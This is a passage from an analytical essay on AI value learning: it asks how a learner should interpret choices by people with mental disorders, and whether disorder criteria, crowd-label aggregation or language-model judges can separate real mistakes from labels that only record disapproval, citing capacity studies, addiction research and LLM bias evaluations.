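People without a disorder also make mistakes, such as signing a contract they haven't read. Grisso and Appelbaum (1995), in *The MacArthur Treatment Competence Study. III*, asked hospital patients and people from the same communities to choose a treatment for an imaginary patient and explain why. The community members matched with heart patients did not have the illnesses under study, yet 43 per cent of them scored in the lowest category for comparing the treatments, against 33 per cent of the heart patients.

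People with disorders also make many choices that express what they value. Anna's fear has nothing to do with her taste for detective novels. It does explain why she has her groceries delivered, but that is still sensible, because she wants to eat and knows she would turn back at the door if she tried to go shopping.

Suppose Anna makes 100 choices in a day and her fear affects ten of them. Eight are sensible adjustments, like the delivery, and two are mistakes. A learner that discards all her choices because she has a disorder loses 98 good pieces of evidence to avoid two bad ones. If it discards only the ten affected choices, it still loses eight good ones. To do better, it needs information about how the disorder led to each choice.

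### A false belief and an unwanted habit

Some disorders change what a person believes. David, who has schizophrenia, refuses a drug because he is convinced that the nurses are poisoning him. Grisso and Appelbaum found that when patients with schizophrenia saw no value in treatment, the most common type of reason they gave was that it was intended to harm them. A learner that overlooked David's belief might conclude that he doesn't want to get better. But we would expect anyone who wants to live to refuse poison, so his refusal is a mistake that reveals ordinary values.

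We can test this by asking what David would do if he were sure the drug was safe. Grisso and Appelbaum used a similar method. They asked patients hypothetical questions that removed the original reason for rejecting treatment, and gave a low score only to those who still insisted that the treatment could not help. If David says he would refuse anyway because the drug makes his hands shake, then his delusion is real but does not affect his choice, and the learner should take the refusal at face value.

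Other disorders disrupt the step from plan to action. Martin checks his stove forty times before bed. He says he knows it is off and hates losing two hours of sleep, and he has asked his wife to take the knobs away at night. A learner that watched him only in the kitchen might infer that he loves checking stoves. But his request to his wife is also behaviour, and it suggests that he wants to stop.

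Martin's disowning of the habit matters, but people can also disown things they want. A man whose church condemns dancing may often say he wishes he could stop, yet keep going out dancing because he loves it. His regret may come only from the disapproval he grew up with. Martin's complaint is different, because the checking would leave him short of sleep even if nobody minded it.

### Wanting and liking

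Addiction is harder to classify, because people disagree about whether an addict wants the drug at all. The American neuroscientist Kent Berridge argues that wanting a reward and liking it depend on different brain systems. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes how he came to this view. In the 1980s most researchers thought that dopamine, one of the brain's chemical messengers, produced pleasure. Berridge and his colleagues removed 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine from two reward areas of rats' brains. The rats never again ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord. But when the researchers put a sweet solution into the rats' mouths, the rats showed the normal signs of liking it, such as licking their lips, as human infants do. When the researchers stimulated the dopamine system in other rats, the animals pursued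 food more eagerly without seeming to like it more.

Studies of people support the distinction. Suppressing dopamine makes people say that they want a reward less, but not that they like it less. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who lack dopamine, give normal ratings to chocolate and milkshakes, even when they are apathetic about getting them.

Robinson and Berridge think that repeated drug use makes the dopamine system of vulnerable people overreact to anything they associate with the drug. They come to want the drug more while liking it the same or less, and the change can last for years. This wanting need not be conscious. In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They said both were worthless and often insisted they had tried them equally, but they had pressed the cocaine button more.

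There is good evidence that wanting and liking can occur separately, although a rat's facial expressions measure pleasure only indirectly. Whether this explains addiction is more disputed. According to a rival theory, addicts take drugs mainly to escape withdrawal and other distress. If so, the drug does give them something they want, at least temporarily. Robinson and Berridge reply that many people relapse when they are not in distress, sometimes months after withdrawal has ended.

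Even if Berridge is right about the brain, a learner still has to decide whether liking or wanting shows what a person values. Paul, for example, lights a cigarette he no longer enjoys. If liking shows what he values, he doesn't value the cigarette. But by the same rule, a woman who sits up all night with her dying mother doesn't value being there, because she doesn't enjoy it. If wanting shows what a person values, Paul values the cigarette highly, even though he has thrown away three packets this week.

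A third candidate is ordinary desire, which has a goal that the person can state. Paul's stated goal is to give up smoking by the spring. *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* points out that Berridge and Robinson put "wanting" in quotation marks to distinguish it from this kind of desire.

In healthy people, wanting and liking usually agree. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* treats cases in which they separate as departures from the norm, often caused by interference with the dopamine system. So a large gap between them might be a sign of dysfunction, but we can't tell from the gap which of the two to trust. A depressed father may get no pleasure from his children's visits and still want them to come. Most of us would say that his wanting shows what he values, but we would discount Paul's. This is presumably because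 we believe that children are worth wanting and cigarettes are not, and we didn't learn that from brain scans.

### Unwise decisions and the ability to decide

Courts and hospitals face a similar problem when a patient refuses treatment. In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* requires them to presume that a person can make her own decisions until someone establishes that she can't. They must not treat a person as unable to decide "merely because he makes an unwise decision". A doctor may take a strange decision as a reason to look more closely at whether the patient can decide, but not as proof that she can't. According to *Psychiatrists' attitudes towards autonomy, best interests and compulsory treatment in anorexia nervosa*, legal tests of capacity in the United Kingdom generally ask whether a person can understand, retain and weigh the relevant information, reach a decision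 and express it.

The Act also requires that a disturbance of the mind or brain cause the inability. A disorder is therefore necessary for incapacity but not sufficient. Helen's family, for example, could not overrule her decision to give away her savings merely by proving that she has a disorder.

To study how often a serious disorder removes the ability to decide, Grisso and Appelbaum tested 75 people recently admitted to hospital with schizophrenia, 92 with major depression and 82 with heart disease. They matched each patient with someone from the community of similar age, race, sex, education and occupation. They measured understanding of information about treatment, reasoning about it, and appreciation, which means acknowledging one's own illness and the possible value of treatment. For understanding and reasoning, they set the threshold for impairment so low that fewer than 5 per cent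 of any community group fell below it.

| Group | Impaired understanding (%) | Impaired reasoning (%) | Impaired appreciation (%) | Adequate on every measure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia | 28.0 | 24.0 | 22.6 | 48.1 |
| Depression | 5.4 | 7.6 | 11.9 | 76.1 |
| Heart disease | 7.3 | 0.0 | 2.4 | 87.8 |
| Community | 2.4 | 2.0 | Not tested | 96.0 |

A learner that assumed nobody with schizophrenia could understand a treatment decision would have been wrong about 72 per cent of these patients, most of whom had been in hospital for only a few days. Some of the others may just have needed a clearer explanation. When the researchers presented the information one part at a time, this group's average score for understanding rose from 4.7 to 6.2 out of 10.

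The true rates of impairment are probably higher, because doctors kept some of the most disturbed patients out of the study. An impaired score is also not a legal finding of incompetence. *Comparison of standards for assessing patients' capacities to make treatment decisions*, which covers the same groups, reports that different measures classified different patients as impaired. The appreciation score depends partly on whether patients agree with their doctors about their symptoms, so a Soviet dissident who correctly denied having the symptoms in his file might have failed this part of the test.

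Estimates also depend on who gets tested. *A meta-review of literature reviews assessing the capacity of patients* summarises a review of 37 studies, in which a median of 71 per cent of psychiatric patients could make decisions about treatment. *Assessments of mental capacity in psychiatric inpatients* examined hospital records, in which clinicians found incapacity in 64 per cent of the admissions they assessed. But they recorded an assessment for only 14 per cent of admissions with schizophrenia, and they probably chose patients whose capacity they already doubted.

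Grisso and Appelbaum note that clinicians usually question a patient's competence only when she refuses the treatment they recommend, and that about 7 per cent of psychiatric inpatients refuse treatment. If that rate holds for schizophrenia, about seven in 100 patients with the disorder refuse, but they estimate that at least 23 in 100 may have seriously impaired decision-making. At least 16 impaired patients would then accept treatment, and clinicians would be unlikely to question their decisions. A learner that relied on hospitals to label which choices are mistakes would therefore mostly learn which patients had disagreed with their doctors.

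An impaired decision can also turn out well. A confused patient may accept a drug without understanding anything about it, and it may be the drug he would have chosen if he had been thinking clearly.

### When the value itself is in dispute

Anorexia nervosa, in which people restrict what they eat to the point of dangerous weight loss, is a hard case for this approach because patients can often explain the risks well. The law firm Hill Dickinson's *Anorexia nervosa and capacity* describes a 2023 English case about a woman the court called Beatrice. She was intelligent and knew she would certainly die if she kept eating so little. The judge still found that anorexia had left her unable to make decisions about nutrition.

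For *Competence to make treatment decisions in anorexia nervosa* (2006), Tan, Hope and colleagues interviewed ten female patients aged 13 to 21 and eight sets of parents. They also gave the patients a standard capacity test, a successor to the instruments in Grisso and Appelbaum's study. In the interviews, they found difficulties in thinking and changes in what the patients valued. They concluded that anorexia may compromise competence in ways that traditional legal approaches miss.

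A commentary, *But I Don't Feel It*, notes that the patients' test scores showed no relationship with the difficulties they described in the interviews. With only ten patients, the study could easily have missed a real relationship. But a test of whether someone understands and weighs information probably would not detect a change in what she cares about.

Two patients who refuse a meal may need different explanations. Clara says that she wants to eat but can't make herself do it. *Problems of Control* reports that participants in studies by Tan and colleagues had great difficulty eating or accepting treatment even when they wanted to. Clara is much like Martin with his stove, and her refusal doesn't show what she wants. Joan says that being thin matters more to her than staying alive. She understands the facts and acts in line with what she says, so if her refusal is a mistake, the mistake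 must be in her values.

Some clinicians call a value like Joan's pathological. *The ability to value* objects that clinicians should not decide which values are correct. If they could, Ruth's doctor might call her love of solitude pathological too. A defender could answer that Joan's value is pathological because anorexia caused it, not because anyone dislikes it. This is a better reason, but it needs evidence specific to Joan. *A lived experience response to the proposed diagnosis of terminal anorexia nervosa* warns of circular reasoning, in which assessors presume that a patient lacks capacity because she has anorexia.

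The figures give little support to a general presumption of incapacity. *Eating disorders and palliative care specialists require definitional consensus and clinical guidance* cites a study by Elzakkers and colleagues in which clinicians judged that 46 of 70 adult women with anorexia had full capacity and 24 had diminished capacity. Doctors' opinions about capacity seem to depend partly on how they regard a patient's values. Takimoto (2022), in *Key components of the mental capacity assessment of patients with anorexia nervosa*, surveyed 223 physicians who treat eating disorders. In Japan, 23 per cent thought that patients with anorexia lack the capacity to decide, as did 32 per cent in Britain and 35 per cent in the United States. The physicians who thought this put more emphasis on pathological values than their colleagues did.

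Many patients are not simply like Clara or Joan. *The ability to value* notes that someone may care intensely about being thin and also not want to die. A learner then has evidence for both values from the patient herself, though her behaviour at meals shows only one.

### Behaviour that is optimal under some beliefs

A result from statistics called the complete class theorem makes it hard to infer from pathological behaviour that a person is reasoning badly. The theorem concerns admissible decision rules. A rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in some. According to *What is value*, every admissible rule is optimal for at least one pair of prior beliefs and cost function, and there may be more than one such pair. Prior beliefs are the probabilities a person starts with, and a cost function measures how bad each outcome is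 for her.

In Martin's case, let *p* be the chance he gives to the stove being on, *L* how bad a fire would be, and 1 how bad it is to get up and look. If he looks only to prevent a fire, another check is worthwhile whenever *pL* is greater than 1.

| Account | *p* | *L* | Benefit of checking | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neighbour | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | 0.1 | Goes to bed |
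| Martin overestimates the danger | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 | Checks |
| Martin dreads fire far more than others do | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 10 | Checks |
| Martin enjoys checking | 0 | 10,000 | 10, from the pleasure of it | Checks |

To explain forty checks, we also have to suppose that looking doesn't reassure him, perhaps because he distrusts his own eyes. Martin is then behaving optimally in each of the last three rows. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a learner can't infer a person's values without knowing how rational that person is. Here Martin is perfectly rational, but his values are still uncertain because we don't know what he believes.

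Psychiatrists who build mathematical models of mental disorder use the theorem to shift attention from faulty reasoning to unusual beliefs. Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2015), in *Optimal inference with suboptimal models*, argue that a patient may draw the best possible inferences from a poor model of the world. They illustrate this with a game in which a player can accept a small offer, between 9 and 35 pence, or wait for 80 pence. The longer she waits, the more likely she is to lose the small offer and the less likely she is to get the large one.

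In simulations of 256 games, players tended to accept the small offer early if they had little confidence that their plans would succeed, or if they had plenty of confidence but thought the offer would probably vanish. Schwartenbeck and colleagues suggest that the first pattern may resemble addiction and the second obsessive-compulsive disorder. The less confident players also varied more in when they accepted, so a researcher with enough data might be able to tell the two apart. Players who underestimated the risk of losing the offer waited too long, and the researchers expect people with addictions to combine this optimism with low confidence. These tendencies have opposite effects on waiting time, so an addicted person's average wait might look normal.

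The paper reports no results from patients, so these are hypotheses about addiction, not findings. The game also makes the learner's job easier than usual, because we can safely assume that nearly everyone prefers 80 pence to 20. We can't make a similar assumption about Joan without deciding the point in dispute.

The theorem does not show that patients reason well. *Bayesian inferences about the self (and others)* accepts that any behaviour is optimal given some beliefs and preferences, but argues that some behaviour undoubtedly comes from broken inference, with dementia as a likely example. Behaviour that is optimal given a strange belief can also involve a disorder, because a dysfunction may have produced the belief. David may reason flawlessly from his belief that the nurses are poisoning him, but his refusal is still a mistake because the belief is false and he wants to live.

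### From "disordered" to "does not want this"

Even when a person has a dysfunction, a learner needs two further claims before it can conclude that she does not want what she chose:

1. Without the dysfunction, she would have chosen differently.
2. What she would have chosen then is what she wants now.

Evidence can support the first claim. If David starts taking the drug once his delusion fades, the delusion was probably why he refused it. The second claim is a normative assumption that can't be drawn from a diagnosis.

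A choice can result from a disorder and still be what the person wants. A bookkeeper might have a stroke and develop a passion for painting. Without the brain damage she would still be spending her evenings on accounts, but that doesn't mean she doesn't want to paint.

The learner could avoid this result by making a weaker assumption, that a choice is a mistake only if the dysfunction stops the person from getting something she already wants more. David wants to live, Martin wants to sleep and Clara wants to eat, so we don't have to imagine what healthier versions of them would value. Definitions of disorder based on a person's goals, such as DeYoung and Krueger's, rest on a similar assumption. Under it, the painter's choice to paint would not count as a mistake, and Joan's refusal would count as one only if it frustrated a stronger wish of hers.

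People who think this gives Joan too little protection can point to patients who later approve of their forced treatment. Tan, Stewart and colleagues (2010), in *Attitudes of patients with anorexia nervosa to compulsory treatment and coercion*, note research suggesting that patients can later change their minds about compulsion. Their approval is some evidence that the illness caused their earlier refusal. But treatment may also have changed what they value. If Helen's parents had locked her up until she lost her faith, she might have thanked them too. If Joan had said during her illness that she was afraid of dying, that would be better evidence than her gratitude afterwards, because nobody could attribute it to the treatment.

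## Could a criterion filter out labels that only record disapproval?

Doctors and relatives often label people's choices as mistakes, and a value learner has to decide which of these labels to believe. A filter is a rule that keeps or drops each label based on the label itself and any evidence about the person. If a criterion for disorder could serve as this rule, the learner might keep the label Anna's relatives give to her turning back at the door and drop the label Ruth's relatives give to her staying in. The filter, its figures and all unattributed arguments about it are the author's own.

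### What a filter could gain

Suppose a community observes 1,000 choices, of which 100 are mistakes, 200 are sound choices that the community disapproves of, and 700 are ordinary choices. People label 80 per cent of the mistakes, 50 per cent of the disapproved choices and 2 per cent of the ordinary ones. Only 80 of the resulting 194 labels are right, even though these people are good at spotting mistakes and seldom label an ordinary choice.

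One filter is unaffected by disapproval and keeps 80 per cent of the right labels and 20 per cent of the wrong ones. A second filter, run by the community, does just as well on mistakes and ordinary choices. But it also keeps 80 per cent of the labels on choices the community disapproves of, because the community sees those choices as mistakes.

| Choices | Number | Labels | Kept by the blind filter | Kept by the community's filter |
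|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes | 100 | 80 | 64 | 64 |
| Sound but disapproved of | 200 | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Neither | 700 | 14 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Total | 1,000 | 194 | 86.8 | 146.8 |
| Share of labels that are right | | 41% | 74% | 44% |

The blind filter makes the labels much more trustworthy, while the community's filter hardly changes them. In general, let *r* be the share of labels that are right before filtering, *s* the share of right labels that the filter keeps, and *f* the share of wrong labels that it keeps. Afterwards the share of right labels is

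*rs* / (*rs* + (1 − *r*)*f*).

The filter multiplies the odds that a label is right by *s*/*f*. The odds here start at 80 to 114. The blind filter multiplies them by 0.8/0.2, or 4. For the community's filter, *f* is 82.8/114, or about 0.73, so it multiplies the odds by only 1.1. A filter helps if *s* is greater than *f* and does harm if *s* is smaller. Since 100 of the 114 wrong labels come from disapproval, *f* depends almost entirely on how the filter handles disapproved choices, and a filter that is excellent at catching careless labels could still be nearly useless.

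Even the blind filter drops 16 right labels, so 36 of the 100 mistakes end up without one. A filter that required a disorder before keeping a label would drop more, because healthy people make mistakes too. Suppose half of the right labels concern people like the man who signs a contract he hasn't read. Requiring a dysfunction would remove all of those, so *s* would fall from 0.8 to 0.4, and only 58 per cent of the surviving labels would be right. Such a filter might also keep a false label on Anna's grocery deliveries, since her fear does explain them.

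### Why agreement does not expose a shared bias

A learner that distrusts one relative's label can ask other relatives for theirs. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) reviews the methods engineers use to combine labels from many people. The simplest is a majority vote. A more refined method, which Dawid and Skene introduced in the 1970s, estimates how often each rater makes each kind of error, using only the pattern of agreement between raters. It assumes that, given the true answer, one rater's errors are independent of another's. Ruth's relatives violate this assumption because they all think solitude is shameful.

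When one relative said that staying in was an illness, the probability of a mistake rose from 50 to 90 per cent, assuming that 90 per cent of real mistakes and 10 per cent of other choices draw such a remark. Suppose the learner now thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the family would say this about any solitary woman 90 per cent of the time, whatever she wanted. If Ruth is not making a mistake, the chance of the remark is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, so hearing it raises the probability of a mistake to only 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5), or 64 per cent.

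Then nine more relatives say the same. A learner that treats the ten remarks as independent multiplies the odds by 1.8 for each one and becomes 99.7 per cent sure that Ruth is making a mistake. But the whole family either has the prejudice or doesn't. If it doesn't, ten wrong remarks are almost impossible, so either Ruth is mistaken or the family is prejudiced. A learner that takes this into account ends up only 67 per cent sure, and a hundred more relatives would not change that.

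Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, prove results of this kind for systems that check labels. If a shared bias is stronger than the raters' ability to tell right from wrong, a method that assumes independence approaches full confidence in a wrong label as the checks accumulate. A method that allows for the bias avoids this false certainty, but repeated checks can't show it which label is right when biased raters endorse a wrong label exactly as often as unbiased raters endorse a right one. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, show that methods assuming independence can keep making the same errors however many judges they add, even if each judge does better than chance. In their examples, a better method succeeds because the judges agree more strongly when one answer is true than when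 the other is, whereas Ruth's family would agree just as strongly either way.

Scoring raters by how often they dissent can make the problem worse. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) proves that, in a method that picks models without labels, a consensus is wrong only where at least half the voters share an error. It also shows that a voter gains by sharing the majority's errors. Under this scoring, the one cousin who understands Ruth would look like the least reliable member of the family.

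If everyone in a community labels alike, the learner effectively has only one rater. According to *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026), a continuous range of error rates and true answers then fits the same labels. The 194 labels in the example could equally have come from raters who made no errors, watching people who made 194 mistakes.

Medical statisticians have the same trouble when they evaluate diagnostic tests without knowing who is ill. Three tests have eight patterns of results, which give seven independent frequencies. There are also seven unknowns: the share of people who are ill and two error rates for each test. If we add even one number for errors that the tests share, there are more unknowns than frequencies. In *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021) met this problem in veterinary and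 human medicine and found that the data no longer gave a unique estimate. *Latent Class Analysis*, an article on tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, reports that even with as many as ten tests it is typically very hard to tell how the tests' errors are related, although the estimates vary substantially with the relationship one assumes.

*Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (2020) offers a partial exception. It proposes taking four classifiers three at a time, solving for their accuracies in each trio, and comparing the answers. If the trios disagree, the errors are probably correlated. This could expose two sisters who copy each other, but not a bias that all four relatives share. If all four are really judging whether a choice is respectable, and doing so independently, the trios will agree perfectly, and the learner will recover their shared standard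 of respectability instead of the truth.

### What outside information would help

The remedies all use information besides the labels. *Latent Class Analysis* recommends a partial gold standard, which means establishing the truth for some cases. *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* uses prior evidence about how often a standard test errs. According to *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, statisticians should ideally use knowledge of how the tests work to decide which ones share errors.

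Some labels that call a choice a mistake can be checked against a gold standard. A chemist can show that David's medicine contains no poison, and a lawyer can show what the unread contract said. But in these cases the facts settle the matter, and disapproval has little to do with it. Even if a family were right about every contract and every medicine, the learner would still not know how often the family is right about solitude.

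Another source of labels can help even if it is biased too. Yang and colleagues prove that a label from a different source favours the true explanation on average, provided that the ratio of bias to accuracy differs between the two sources. Ruth's colleagues may have prejudices of their own, but if they don't mind solitude, their opinion is more useful to the learner than an eleventh relative's. The proof still requires some outside knowledge of the raters, because it assumes the learner already knows how strongly the bias affects each source.

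The learner could also assume that solitary women make mistakes no more often than sociable women. Suppose people label 100 of every 1,000 choices by sociable women as mistakes, and 400 of every 1,000 by solitary women. If the assumption holds and the labels on sociable women are accurate, at least 300 of the 400 labels are false. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) studies a similar situation, in which a biased rater marks some good candidates from a disadvantaged group as bad. It proves that if good candidates are equally common in both groups and the labels are not too noisy, a learner can recover the best possible classifier by requiring it to accept the same share of those labelled good in each group.

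This would protect Ruth, but her relatives would reject the assumption, since they think solitary women do make more mistakes. The assumption is also false for some groups. Women who are terrified of leaving home do fail more often to do what they want, so a learner that relied on the assumption would throw out true labels on Anna. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) shows that a fairness rule can reduce accuracy for the group whose labels were right if it ignores how errors differ between groups.

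*Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2019) notes that the relation between true and biased labels is usually unknown, and that the true labels are hard to learn without further assumptions. Much of the research avoids this difficulty by assuming that labels flip at random, or at a rate that depends only on the true label. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) explains that researchers do this partly because they poorly understand the real causes of labelling errors. Disapproval fits neither assumption, because people disapprove of particular kinds of choice.

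People may agree about who is irrational because they share normative assumptions or because they share a prejudice. Armstrong and Mindermann take such agreement as a sign of shared assumptions, which a learner might use. People probably do share some, but a learner that had only their verdicts could not tell whether it was learning from those assumptions or from a prejudice.

### Where would a criterion get its evidence?

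A criterion for disorder could supply the outside information if the learner could apply it without asking the same people for their verdict again.

| Criterion | What the filter needs to know | Could a learner find out without human verdicts? |
|---|---|---|
| Known lesion (Szasz) | The result of a scan or laboratory test | Yes, but most psychiatric diagnoses have no such test |
| Subnormal function (Boorse) | How well a part works, the reference class and the cut-off | It could measure some functions, but people must choose the class and the cut-off |
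| Failed evolved function (Wakefield) | What a mechanism evolved to do and whether it still does it | Sometimes for vision or memory, hardly ever for sociability |
| Harm | How the person is worse off | Partly, if her own wishes set the standard |
| Failure to do what one intends, or to approach one's goals (Fulford, DeYoung and Krueger) | Her intentions or goals | Only by solving part of the learner's original problem |

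Psychiatrists have few tools that don't rely on people's descriptions. Raballo, Ravenda and Mira (2025), in *Diagnosing schizophrenia spectrum disorders*, contrast psychiatry with fields that rely heavily on laboratory tests and imaging, and say that psychiatric assessment fundamentally depends on understanding patients' narratives. This need not be a problem if a patient tells her own story, but Ruth's file might contain mostly what her relatives told the doctor.

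Boorse's theory concerns how well a part works, and a count of someone's outings measures only behaviour. The theory looks the most promising for a machine because a phone can record how often millions of people go out without anyone judging them, but Ruth and Anna would have the same count. A machine also can't replace measurement by asking a language model what is typical. *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026) collected 28,800 simulated responses from four models, varying race, gender identity, income and relationship status, and found that the responses did not resemble the epidemiology of any real population.

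To use the goal-based criteria, the learner must already know what Ruth wants, but evidence of a person's goals can be found in many places. If Anna has bought train tickets, asked her brother to walk with her and cried when the train left, the learner has good evidence that she wants to go out, and it can check her relatives' label against that evidence. There would be less evidence of a wish that a person had tried to conceal all her life. The criteria therefore work best as a check on consistency, and the learner needs other evidence of what the person wants.

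### Language models as judges of disorder

A learner could ask a language model to apply the criterion. The model has access to much more psychiatry than Ruth's relatives do and lacks their shame about her. *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Mental Health*, a review, finds that models generally do well on written psychiatric cases, sometimes as well as professionals. In *Comparing Generative Artificial Intelligence and Mental Health Professionals for Clinical Decision-Making*, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude picked the intended diagnosis and treatment in every case involving trauma. Llama picked obsessive-compulsive disorder in only 62.5 per cent of the cases meant to show it, and post-traumatic stress disorder in the rest. It made these errors only when the story included sexual trauma, perhaps because it gave that detail more weight than the symptoms.

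These cases have an intended answer, so a high score shows that a model agrees with whoever wrote them. If the writers shared a prejudice, the model would score well by reproducing it. *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* cites work in which models' accuracy at recognising depression ranged from near chance to near perfect. Of the 29 studies of screening and diagnosis in *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings*, only two were prospective, meaning that they followed real patients forward in time.

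Bias tests are more relevant to the filter because they keep the medical facts fixed and change only who the patient is. *Mount Sinai flags AI bias in clinical decision-making*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes one such test, published in April 2025. Researchers in New York gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each rewritten for 32 patient profiles, and collected 1.7 million recommendations. According to TechTarget, the models recommended mental health assessments for some patients labelled LGBTQIA+ about six to seven times more often than the clinical facts warranted. Some of these patients might benefit from an assessment, which is not a diagnosis. But a filter with the same bias would keep false labels on the people who already attract the most disapproval.

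In *New Model, Old Risks*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on GPT-5 with 500 cases. They found no improvement over GPT-4o and apparently worse results on several measures. Models released since may behave differently.

Other results are less alarming. *Somatic in the East, Psychological in the West* (2025) summarises a study by Bouguettaya and colleagues in which four models mostly gave the same psychiatric diagnosis whatever the patient's race, though their treatment advice often changed when the patient was African American. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* reviews 11 studies of racial and ethnic bias, some of which found little or none. The bias may also depend on small details of wording, which would make a fixed correction hard to apply. *Gender Associations in LLM-Mediated ADHD Self-Diagnosis* (2026) found that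 the strength and even the direction of GPT-4o's gender associations varied with how the text indicated gender, for instance by a name or an explicit word.

These tests change a patient's race, gender, income or sexuality. To find out whether a model could protect Ruth, researchers would have to change how respectable her conduct seems. They could describe the same solitary week as the life of a nun, a novelist or an unemployed woman whose family is ashamed of her, and see whether the model's assessment changed. They could also vary how certain the family sounds. In a similar study, *When conviction outpaces evidence*, Qin, Bai and colleagues (2026) wrote 24 scenarios about people who suspected they had attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. They tested whether ChatGPT, Gemini and Doubao could distinguish stronger evidence from a user's growing conviction, and reported failures to do so.

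Asking several models instead of one may not help much, because they learn from overlapping text. Balasubramanian and colleagues list shared training data, designs and prompts among the reasons models' errors are correlated. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) found that a single model matched the human consensus slightly better than a jury of models did when judging replies to users with signs of psychosis. That was one comparison, and other juries might do better.

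### Clinicians' ratings in chatbot training

Companies already use clinicians' judgments to shape how chatbots respond to troubled users. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) says that more than 170 clinicians helped, some by writing ideal replies and others by rating the model's replies for safety. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies and found that the new model gave 39 to 52 per cent fewer undesirable ones than GPT-4o.

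The clinicians rated the chatbot's replies, not the users' choices, so their ratings are not mistake labels. But to decide whether a reply is desirable, a clinician often has to judge whether the user's belief is a delusion or their attachment is unhealthy. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user says they would rather talk to AIs than to real people. The model thanks them, says they deserve connection with others too, and asks what makes talking to it easier. That reply would suit a lonely man who has given up on making friends. Ruth might say the same sentence and mean it, and she would hear a polite version of what her relatives tell her. OpenAI's guidelines target attachment that comes at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations, which should exempt her, but one sentence isn't enough to tell which kind of user wrote it.

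OpenAI reports that the clinicians agreed on 71 to 77 per cent of ratings and calls this fair reliability, but some of that agreement is chance. If two clinicians each randomly rated 70 per cent of replies as desirable, they would agree 58 per cent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). Agreement of 74 per cent would then be only 38 per cent of the way from chance to perfect agreement, which is a Cohen's kappa of 0.38. OpenAI doesn't say how common each rating was, so the real kappa may differ. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a language model agreed with human experts on 77.9 to 86.8 per cent of counselling dialogues, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39.

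Clinicians can agree much less than this. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists each rated the same 360 chatbot replies on eight factors. The intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 when raters give each reply the same score, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, while researchers usually want at least 0.40. The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Each applied a coherent clinical philosophy consistently, so their disagreement was not random. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) also distinguishes careless raters from those with a different standard. Averaging the ratings tends to cancel out careless errors, but it also hides differences in standards.

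Such disagreement is useful to a learner worried about prejudice because it shows that a question is open. Complete agreement would be harder to interpret, because clinicians would also agree about Ruth if they all thought a solitary life was sick.

OpenAI also mentions a problem with any filter. If a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose a test of 10,000 people catches the one who is sick and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others, or about 100 people. A second filter as good as the blind one in the example would raise the odds that a flagged person is sick from 1:100 to 4:100, so about 96 per cent of the remaining flags would still be wrong.

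### Using a criterion without filtering

Keeping or dropping each label is crude. In the first example, 74 per cent of the labels that the blind filter kept were right, but so were 16 of the 107 that it dropped (15 per cent). A learner could instead weight each label by how likely it is to be right, relying fairly heavily on a label that passed and slightly on one that failed. It would then lose less if the criterion turned out to be poor. It would still have to treat the ten relatives as a single source, or the small weights would add up to near certainty again. The right weights also depend on how well the criterion works on disapproved choices, which the learner doesn't know.

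The learner could also check whether raters still apply a label when the disapproved feature is hidden, as Hooker's judges rated test records without knowing who was gay. This is easy if the rater is a language model, because the learner can edit a description and ask again. It could remove the Soviet engineer's leaflets from his file, or replace Ruth's relatives' complaints with a plain account of her week. If the label disappears, it probably depended on the part that was removed. The check is harder when the disapproved feature is the choice itself. We can hide Ruth's reputation but not her solitude, because the label is about her solitude. The learner could instead ask the relatives about a woman who sees just as few people because she lives alone to pray. If they revere her but call Ruth ill, their label depends on something other than solitude. If they call both women ill, they may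 only have a broader prejudice.

Kendell asks whether a person would still be worse off if others treated her as they treat one another. A learner with data from many towns could also apply this question by comparing solitary women in towns that accept them with similar women in towns that don't. If the women are content in tolerant towns and miserable in hostile ones, the hostility is a likely cause of the misery, and the learner should not count that misery as evidence that solitude is a mistake. This comparison requires the women's own reports rather than their neighbours' judgments. But women who move to tolerant towns may differ from those who stay behind, and some still feel ashamed after they move.

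Perhaps the most useful thing a learner can do is to avoid settling the question. Suppose it is choosing between three ways of helping Ruth, with these invented values:

| Action | Value if she wants company | Value if she likes solitude | Average at 67% | Average at 99.7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill her house with guests every week | 10 | −10 | 3.3 | 9.9 |
| Offer one visit that she can refuse | 6 | −1 | 3.7 | 6.0 |
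| Leave her alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

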